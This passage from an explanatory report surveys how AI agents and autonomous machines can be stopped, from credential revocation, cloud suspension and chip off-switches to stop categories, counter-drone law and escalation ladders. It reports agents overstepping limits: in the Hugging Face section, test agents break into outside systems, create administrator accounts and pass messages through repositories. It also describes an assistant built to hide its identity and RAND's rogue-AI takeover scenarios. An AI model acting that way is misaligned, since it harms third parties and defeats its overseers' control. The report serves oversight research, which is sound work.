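Delegated tasks can also continue after the agent that started them is cut off. If a purchasing agent has already asked a checkout agent to buy a desk, logging out the purchasing agent does not stop the checkout agent. The issuer could tie the second agent's credential to the first one's, so that cancelling the first cancels both, but this works only at shops that check the whole chain of credentials.

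### Lessons from automated trading

Stock markets have dealt with fast, faulty programs for longer than most industries. The best-known failure occurred at Knight Capital, a large American broker, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in a 2013 order. In late July 2012, Knight installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million.

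If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have saved about $409 million. Knight's staff instead searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

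A cancel-all control withdraws every unfilled order. It would not have saved Knight alone, because it can't reverse completed trades and the faulty servers would have kept sending new orders. A firm also needs to block new orders and then decide what to do with the shares it never meant to buy.

Since January 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind each order. Exchanges must be able to cancel a member's orders themselves, for example if the member's own systems have failed.

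US rules are less uniform. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. It was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The rule does not specifically require a cancel-all control, although exchanges such as Nasdaq offer one. The US futures regulator proposed requiring such controls at some trading firms in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

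Trading firms can cancel orders more easily than the purchasing agent's operator can, because their orders go to a limited number of exchanges that all accept the same cancel instruction. No single instruction works across all the shops, banks and websites that an office agent might use. The company could build a partial substitute by keeping its own list of the agent's open orders, logins and delegated tasks, so that one command could cancel or revoke each of them.

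### When a website can exclude an agent

A website's owner can try to detect an unwanted agent and block it. If the agent returns in disguise, the owner may want a court's help, and US courts have disagreed for more than 25 years about when to give it.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay sued Bidder's Edge for copying its auction listings with a program that made about 100,000 requests a day. eBay had blocked 169 internet addresses, but Bidder's Edge switched to others. The court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, based on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with somebody's belongings. The program used less than 2% of eBay's capacity, but the judge feared that other companies would do the same if he allowed it. In 2003, California's Supreme Court made this claim harder to use by requiring harm to the computer system itself.

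Website owners turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook's win against a company called Power Ventures established that a platform can revoke an outsider's access even if its users consent. But the law protects public pages much less. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that scraping public data is not access without authorization. That early ruling left in place an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ by technical means. hiQ still lost in 2022, when the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

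*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can find and buy products on Amazon from inside customers' password-protected accounts. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* recounts that Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself. Identification would have allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whether or not its users had given permission.

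The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with instructions for the next step.
4. The user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. They limited the ruling to access under this law and a similar California one, and said Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

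Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint to rely more on contract law, and the case continues. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed some of the new claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August ruling would offer Perplexity much less protection for any version that contacted Amazon from Perplexity's own servers.

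The ruling did not require Amazon to serve agents. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that Muse was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon complains that Muse also does not identify itself, so Amazon must have found another way to recognise it.

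Relying on terms of service shifts the legal risk to the agent's users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could face serious liability if they don't check every site's terms. He also accepts that websites need some power to exclude programs, if only to fend off attacks. Amazon has little to gain from suing its own customers, so it will probably rely mostly on technical blocks and account suspensions. That seems better than treating shoppers as hackers, as long as customers who lose an account can appeal.

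### Model providers and cloud hosts

One company often hosts an agent's model while another hosts the program that calls the model at each step. If the model's host closes the operator's account, the agent stops at its next step. But the program still has its memory and passwords, and the operator may need to change only a few settings to connect it to another company's model. If the program's host shuts down the server instead, the model account stays open and the operator can restart a saved copy of the program elsewhere. Stopping a determined operator therefore requires both companies to act.

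A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026 because it couldn't sort users by nationality. This doesn't work for models that operators have already downloaded.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud companies already suspend accounts and limit customers' access to AI chips. Customers can respond by moving to a less regulated country or splitting the work among several providers, and cloud companies have no control over computers that the operator owns.

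The cloud company also needs to know whom to cut off. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. The classifiers would also miss many agents, because an agent that pays per request to use a model needs only an ordinary server.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

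In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, but it could detect and stop the intrusion because everything it had to shut off was its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it closed the weaknesses, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. At that point, it still did not know which model had powered the attack.

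But Hugging Face couldn't stop agents on someone else's computers. Other OpenAI agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, when an alert led the company to investigate. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved. Its staff had preserved files that the agents kept in an outside account, and some contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it might have taken longer to link its agents to Hugging Face.

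OpenAI had to cut off its agents at several layers:

- It stopped the tests that were running and blocked new ones.
- In the first hours of 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used to exchange messages.
- It initially denied all outbound network access from that research environment.
- By 23 July, its teams had reported shutting down all work involving the main family of models, and it had locked away the weights.
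- On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the intrusion, and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because little traffic went to it.

OpenAI owned the models and had full authority over the tests, but still took nine days to find all the versions it has reported. A regulator or court working from outside would probably need longer.

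OpenAI could also have stopped the test much earlier, but its staff misjudged the danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' message board on 27 June, about two weeks before the main intrusion, but on-call staff decided to let the test continue.

The incident also showed how blocks by model providers can hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours, a task that would usually take days.

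### Off-switches built into chips

Since an operator can move an agent from one cloud company to another, some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce a stop. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a chip that works only while it keeps receiving permission. This design is safer than one that waits for a signal to turn off, because the owner could block that signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

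The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or directing data, and works as follows:

1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
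5. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops working when none are left.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. To unlock a chip illegally, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

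Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down honest users. But a chip could then run for days after the authority had stopped renewing its licence. An owner could make the licence last even longer by using the chip slowly, because the block counts operations, not hours.

The licence keys are another weakness. Anyone who stole them could authorise any chip, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that relied on them. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence.

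The design is mainly meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. It could still do that if an attacker laboriously unlocked a few chips, but a few can be enough to run an agent. A basic off-switch would also stop everything else running on the chip, such as a weather forecast. To avoid that disruption, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing AI work instead of switching off the whole chip.

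Most of these controls do not exist yet. Ansari rated their readiness in April 2026:

| Control | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending cloud customers | In use | Customers can move elsewhere |
| Export controls on chips | In use | Buyers can obtain chips through third countries |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term | Someone might fake the signals |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research | New chips take years to design and spread |
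| Disabling chips remotely | Needs research | Many governments would reject foreign control |
| Limiting connections between chips | Mostly speculative | Developers are learning to train models over slow connections |

Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing chips would remain outside the system throughout the transition, but argues that controlling new chips would still be worthwhile because the uncontrolled share would shrink as old ones wore out. This is a good argument for starting early, but chip controls would not help with an agent that has to be stopped this year.

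### Shutting down networks and power

A data centre's staff can already disconnect a server from the network in seconds, or cut its power. Cutting power to a whole building also stops every other customer's work, and staff have to disable the backup batteries and generators. None of these steps erases a copy saved on a disk, so the agent could return when someone restored the power.

These local measures work only if somebody knows where the agent is running. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. The paper examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and finds that none is likely to be reliable.

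One option is to shut down the internet by corrupting traffic routing, disabling the system that translates website names into addresses, or physically disconnecting key equipment. This could make it harder for an AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete. It would also severely disrupt essential services and hinder the people trying to respond.

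A more drastic measure is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a field of at least 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land at that level would take about 150 explosions. Many computers might still survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside it tenfold, and large computing facilities may be well shielded. The pulses could also wreck the electricity grid, which people would need for recovery, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

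Vermeer's remaining option is to release another AI to fight the rogue one. It could be a simple self-copying program that competes for computing resources, or a more capable AI that hunts the rogue AI down. This would be more selective than an electromagnetic pulse or a global internet shutdown, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and its makers might lose control of it too.

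## Stopping and confining physical machines

Anyone restricting a physical machine has to plan for the effects of its weight and speed. Shutting down an office agent's server stops that copy of the agent, but a taxi that loses power at 50 kilometres an hour keeps rolling, and a drone that loses power in flight falls. Someone restricting such a machine can, in rough order of increasing severity, limit its speed or force, keep it out of certain areas, order it to pull over or land, trigger an emergency stop, immobilise it, seize it, or disable it by force.

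### Limits on speed and force

The mildest restriction lets a machine keep working but leaves it less able to hurt anyone. Limiting speed is especially effective because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a vehicle moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then slows at a steady rate a, it stops after a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a)

With a half-second delay and firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a taxi needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 7.5 metres from 25 km/h. Designers also cap the force of robot arms so that an arm does not crush a worker it bumps into.

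A manufacturer can sometimes add limits to a whole fleet by software update. Perez gives the example of Tesla's 2023 recall of about two million cars over Autosteer, a feature that helps steer the car. Tesla sent an update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. This is far less disruptive than grounding a fleet, but it works only if the car's own software applies the new limit correctly.

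### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a machine must not cross, or that marks an area it must leave. California's emergency geofencing orders apply to driverless taxis, but geofences have been used longest on drones. Fortune (2015) described the system used by DJI, the world's largest drone maker. The drone compared its position from satellite navigation with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter them or take off inside them. Users with verified accounts could unlock some zones.

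DJI has since turned these barriers into warnings, starting in Europe in January 2024. According to DJI (2025), the change applied in the United States from 13 January 2025. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reported that the remaining countries would follow from 17 November 2025. The app still shows a prominent alert to a pilot near an airport, but it no longer prevents takeoff.

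DJI had some good reasons to stop enforcing its geofences. It introduced them in 2013, when drone rules were sparse, and regulators now publish their own maps and require most drones to broadcast an identifier. DJI's map also did not always match the law, so pilots with official permission, including emergency responders, could wait hours or days for an unlock code. The system could prevent a drone from taking off, which is hard to reconcile with DJI's claim that it was always educational and never an enforcement tool.

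The old system had gaps too. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* explains that a drone could receive data on a new temporary zone only if it had an internet connection before the flight. In January 2025, days before the American change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, despite a temporary ban on flights there. DroneDJ reported that the pilot received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine.

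DJI has moved from regimentation to sanctions. That is defensible when a human pilot reads the warning and fears the fine, but it makes much less sense for a drone that flies itself, because nobody may be looking at the app. Regulators could let human pilots override a warning but require that self-flying drones be blocked from entering the same zone.

### Remote commands and lost connections

If a machine is already somewhere it shouldn't be, its operator can send a command to pull over or land. This works only while the machine has a connection, so its designers have to decide what it should do without one.

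Railways faced a similar problem long before radio. Crews clipped small explosive charges to the track behind a stalled train. The driver of the next train had to stop on hearing one explode, then proceed with caution. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book under which the absence of any further signal counted as a danger signal.

Applying the rule "stop when contact is lost" literally to a driverless taxi would be risky. Anyone with a jammer could strand the taxi, and a network fault could leave hundreds of them blocking the streets. Carrying on as normal would also be risky, because anyone could block the signal and leave the taxi driving without remote control. A better default is to finish the current manoeuvre, pull over somewhere out of the way and wait. DJI's drones similarly return to their starting point by default when they lose contact with their controller or their battery runs low.

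Attackers can also target a remote stop channel. Perez describes a software agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. A taxi company should therefore sign its stop commands, and number or date them so that nobody can record a genuine command and replay it.

Attackers can target even a system built solely for safety. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. An attacker who secretly disabled a fleet's stop system could do more harm than one who stopped every vehicle, because nobody would know the system had failed until they needed it.

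But signatures and passwords work poorly in emergencies. Perez imagines an agent that lets an internet-connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. A physical button would let the child stop it.

Stop buttons that anyone can press invite pranks. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because an abrupt stop could make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. For most machines near the public, it seems best to let anyone press a stop button on the machine itself, but to require authentication to stop it remotely or restart it.

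### The three stop categories

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. The definitions come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for users of the company's robot arms:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then cuts the power.
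- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says designers choose among the stop categories by assessing the machine's risks. wenglor's *Stop Category* says categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency but category 2 is not. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a fault could set the machine moving again while someone is reaching into it.

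The standard was not written for taxis or drones, but the same distinctions help to show what each machine needs.

| Category | Robot arm | Driverless taxi | Flying drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cut power at once | Acceptable if brakes lock the joints, though the gripper may drop its load | Dangerous at speed, because the taxi may lose steering or powered braking | The drone falls |
| 1: stop, then cut power | Usually best, because the arm slows under control | Best: pull over, brake, set the parking brake, power down | Best: land, then switch off the motors |
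| 2: stop, keep power on | Good for a short pause in normal work | Good for waiting at a red light | Hovering, which lasts only as long as the battery |

A Category 1 stop relies on the machine's controls working for a few more seconds. If the controls are faulty, a robot arm can fall back on a timer that cuts the power anyway. A drone has no equally good fallback, so it may need a parachute or a second, independent flight controller.

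### When cutting the power causes harm

Any stopped machine, like the robot with the full mug of water, must be left in a safe state. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to halt them "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it does not define the term. What counts as safe depends on the machine and where it is.

A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe when it is still and unpowered, but a humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can make a walking humanoid fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. For example, a heavy robot stopped to avoid bumping into a worker could fall on them instead. Crouching or sitting before the power went off would be safer, if the robot had time.

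If a drone's motors stop at height h, it hits the ground at a speed of √(2gh), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, ignoring air resistance. From 50 metres, that is about 31 metres per second, or 113 km/h. The fall takes 3.2 seconds, so a drone flying forward at 15 metres per second could land almost 50 metres from where it lost power. Whoever cuts the motors therefore has to consider everyone within that distance, not just those directly underneath.

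Flight termination means deliberately ending a drone's flight early, which can be done gently by landing in the nearest clear field. Cutting the motors makes sense only when letting the drone continue would be worse, for example if it is over empty ground and heading for a crowd. Regulators also allow for safe landings when they ground airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing.

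Where a ground robot stops also matters. A delivery robot that stops on a wide pavement is mostly a nuisance, but a locomotive destroyed one that got stuck on a railway line, according to a headline in Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*.

Sometimes the safest response to a stop request is to keep moving for a while. On modern British trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that people can get out safely. But passengers need to know this is happening. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little response and could not open the doors, so about 13 climbed out onto the track. A driverless taxi that must travel another 200 metres to stop safely should tell its passengers so at once.

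### Standards for industrial, mobile and humanoid robots

Safety standards are fairly mature for fixed and wheeled robots but still less developed for humanoids. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of its standard for industrial robot installations in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety*, a separate standard for driverless trucks covers warehouse robots.

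| Standard | What it covers | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2 | Industrial robot applications and cells | Published, 2025 edition |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots | Published, 2023 edition |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition, with a replacement in final approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots, including humanoids | Committee draft |

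BSI, the British standards body, identified the gap that the new draft standard is meant to fill. The standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of robots moving around, and the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance themselves. According to ISO, the draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Its scope is therefore based on the problem with category 0 stops, which cut power immediately.

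Warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance from people and stopping when someone comes too close. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that this principle does not suit humanoids, which are built to touch and handle things.

The draft also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A humanoid that helps in a shop or a home would come under ISO 13482 instead, and ISO lists the replacement for that standard as a final draft. The trade site RobotToday reports that China already has a complete national standard for humanoids. Outside China, a factory that buys a humanoid before ISO finishes its humanoid standard will have to rely heavily on its own risk assessment to decide what the emergency stop should do.

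### Lac-Mégantic and the need to hold a stopped machine

A stopped machine must also be kept from moving again. One failure to do this involved an ordinary train with a human crew. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic.

The engineer set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two other cars, but the railway's rules required at least nine. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* concluded that hand brakes alone would have held the train only if the engineer had set between 17 and 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the hand brakes seemed to be enough.

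The air brakes depended on a compressor in the lead locomotive, the only locomotive still running. That locomotive caught fire later that evening. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. They put out the fire, and then everyone left.

With the compressor off, air leaked out of the brakes. The train had another set of brakes that should apply automatically when pressure drops, but the pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger them. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

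Shutting down the burning locomotive was a reasonable response to the fire, but it also removed part of what was holding the train. The track foreman the railway sent to the scene had no background in operating locomotives. The board found 18 causes and contributing factors behind the disaster, including poor training and weak oversight.

The board later called for more physical defences against runaway trains. The Canadian government ordered railways to protect unattended locomotives from unauthorised entry, remove the handles that set their direction, and stop leaving trains unattended on main tracks if they included loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

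The same precautions make sense for autonomous machines. A taxi parked on a hill needs a brake that holds without power, and a robot arm needs joints that lock. Engineers should test the brake with everything else switched off, because a test with the power on can repeat the mistake made at Nantes. They should also put instructions on the machine for firefighters and tow-truck drivers, who may never have seen such a machine.

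### Immobilisation, seizure and city bans

Immobilising a machine means preventing it from moving, for instance with a wheel clamp or a lock on its motors. Seizure goes further by taking the machine away from its operator, which prevents the operator from switching it back on and preserves the logs that investigators may need.

In documented cases, cities have mostly banned delivery robots or limited where they can go, rather than impounding them. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that Toronto has prohibited robots from using its pavements since 2021 and that San Francisco restricts them to less busy areas. Chicago has banned them from two small areas. The council in Glendale, California, was considering a temporary ban after robots appeared without warning. Councillors did not know at first which company was supplying the robots, which would have made it hard to fine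 anyone.

One of the Chicago restrictions followed a survey in which an alderman, Daniel La Spata, asked residents of his ward whether two companies, Coco and Serve Robotics, should expand there. Of the roughly 500 people who replied, nearly 83% strongly disagreed. La Spata blocked the expansion but let Coco keep operating in the part of the ward it already served, according to Futurism. The true level of opposition may be lower, because online surveys attract people with strong opinions.

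A ban is crude because it also applies to robots that behave well, but it is easy to enforce, since any robot on a forbidden pavement is breaking the rule. Impoundment would be a useful addition for robots that break down and block the way, and a Glendale councillor says he has seen this happen. A city could tow the robot, charge the operator for its return and require an explanation before releasing it.

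Confiscation is more established for drones. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warned that anyone who flew a drone into restricted airspace around the 2026 World Cup without permission might have it confiscated, pay up to $100,000 or face criminal charges.

### Bringing down a drone by force

Police can jam a drone's radio link, feed it false signals, take over its controls, catch it or shoot it down. Jamming may have little effect on a drone that flies itself, because it does not need instructions from a pilot. Taking control of a drone and landing it is usually safest for people below, but this works only if the equipment can break into that model's communications.

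In the United States, federal laws against destroying aircraft, interfering with radio signals and hacking computers long limited what police could do to stop drones. Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments exemptions in 2018. The SAFER SKIES Act, signed in December 2025, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies, as Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) explains.

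The rules that implement the Act took effect on 1 July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two kinds of certificate. The first lets officers detect drones and warn their pilots, and they can qualify for it online. The second lets them jam, seize or destroy drones, and generally requires two weeks of residential training with the FBI. Officers who do this must also decide that the drone poses a credible threat and respond in proportion to it.

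Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists further conditions for operations that may involve disabling a drone:

- The agency gives notice at least 30 days ahead and submits a signed plan at least seven days ahead.
- It tells air traffic control within five minutes of switching on its equipment, or as soon as practicable.
- It reports what happened within 48 hours.

An officer with only the online certificate may not disable a drone even in an emergency. An untrained officer who jams the wrong signal or drops a drone on a crowd could easily cause more harm than the drone would have. The larger problem is that the FBI's centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July. Long notice periods also work better for planned events, such as football matches, than for drones that turn up unexpectedly, although prisons and other permanent sites can get a plan approved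 for up to a year.

Jamming can affect people who have nothing to do with the drone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise equipment that emits radio signals. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, argues that one ruling conflicts with the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations* (2026). Local counter-drone powers will expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them (FCC, 2026).

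The new American powers do not extend to private contractors, so guards hired by a stadium can't lawfully rely on them to shoot down a drone. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *New powers for Defence personnel to defeat drones* said in February 2026 that only the police and certain other agencies could interfere with drones to prevent crime. Reported drone incidents near British defence sites rose from 126 in 2024 to 266 in 2025, and the government proposed letting authorised defence staff act without police help. Its bill also covered drones on land and in water.

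Some European governments are starting to give companies powers to bring down drones. Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) reported in October that some utilities wanted permission to shoot drones down because they feared attacks that could cut off power to millions of people. The rules vary widely between countries, and it is not always clear who has the right to order a response. A power company's guards may reach a threatened substation sooner than the police, but before they bring down a drone they need to know whether it belongs to an attacker or to a contractor inspecting the lines, and what is beneath it.

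## Escalation from warning to shutdown

An enforcer who notices a violation can respond with anything from a warning to physical restriction, such as a wheel clamp. Always starting with the harshest response would stop many honest agents by mistake, but dangerous agents could do more damage if the enforcer always started with the mildest. Escalation means deciding in advance which response to use first and when to move to a harsher one.

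### The order of responses

Recent proposals escalate in much the same order. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) starts with throttling, or limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then moves to pausing the agent, isolating it from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, shutting it down for good. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for financial firms, moves from closer monitoring to reduced authority, isolation and a controlled shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their systems, according to SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*.

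The table shows how a company might apply this order to its purchasing agent, with a driverless taxi in the last row. The triggers and times are illustrative.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | One minor breach | The runtime gate | 30 days | No repeat |
| Closer monitoring | A second minor breach, or unusual behaviour | The gate | 7 days | A normal week |
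| Throttling | A doubtful alert about costly harm | The gate | Until review, within an hour | A reviewer clears the alert |
| Loss of a capability | Confirmed misuse of one tool | The agent's manager | Until repair, with a weekly review | The repair passes a test |
| Quarantine | Signs of malfunction or tampering | Security staff | 48 hours | Staff find and fix the fault |
| Suspension | Strong evidence of a serious violation | Security staff, or the gate in an emergency | 14 days | Staff explain the cause and restore access in stages |
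| Shutdown | Violations that other measures can't contain | A senior manager | None | Fresh approval, as for a new agent |
| Physical restraint | A taxi that won't stop, or an operator that won't stop it | Police or another authorised official | Until inspection | The taxi passes the inspection |

A quarantined agent may keep running, but only where it can't affect other systems. A suspended agent stops running, though the company keeps its memory and settings. A shutdown also cancels the agent's credentials and delegated tasks. Physical restraint comes last because it usually needs the most legal authority. It isn't always the harshest measure, since clamping one parked taxi is milder than shutting down the software that drives the whole fleet.

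Intermediate steps matter because stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. *MI9* (2025) gives the example of a trading agent that is terminated after making a risky trade but before making the second trade that would offset the risk. The paper therefore proposes letting a suspect agent finish its current task while blocking new plans until a person has reviewed it. If that isn't enough, the agent's tools become read-only. The strictest level moves the agent into a simulation, where its tools return realistic replies but have no real effect. Restrictions also have to cover any agents it has started, or it could pass the forbidden work to them.

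Letting an agent finish its current task is a bad idea if that task is the violation. Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee stopping it. In 1,033 invented scenarios, which language models both wrote and judged, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts as they happened.

Restoring an agent to service needs as much care as escalating restrictions on it. An agent that learns from experience may have stored whatever caused the problem, such as a malicious instruction from a web page, and could read it again if staff merely restart the agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording which stored item triggered the incident and whether the agent had created anything else from it.

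### Ostrom's commons and the enforcement pyramid

The idea of starting small comes partly from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people share resources that are easy to overuse, such as fisheries and irrigation systems. She looked for specific rules that always worked and found none, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight general principles. Failed arrangements usually lacked them, according to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*.

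One of Ostrom's principles is graduated sanctions, like those in the simulated market. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Elinor Ostrom & 8 rules for managing the Commons*, she observed that banning rule-breakers usually led to resentment. People will follow burdensome rules if they believe that most of their neighbours do too. A small penalty shows everyone that somebody is watching, without driving out a farmer who took too much water once in a dry year.

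That farmer will still depend on the same canal next year, but a purchasing agent may not exist next week. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still tries to adapt community sanctions to agents. After a verified breach, each agent that deals with the offender would narrow the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, then restore it once the offender had put things right. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct. Even if it doesn't, the narrower standing would limit the harm the offender could do while it lasted.

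The other main source of the idea is the enforcement pyramid, which Ayres and Braithwaite developed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) for governments that regulate companies. Regulators settle most cases at the base, through persuasion. In the book's main example, the steps above persuasion are, in ascending order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and permanent loss of the licence.

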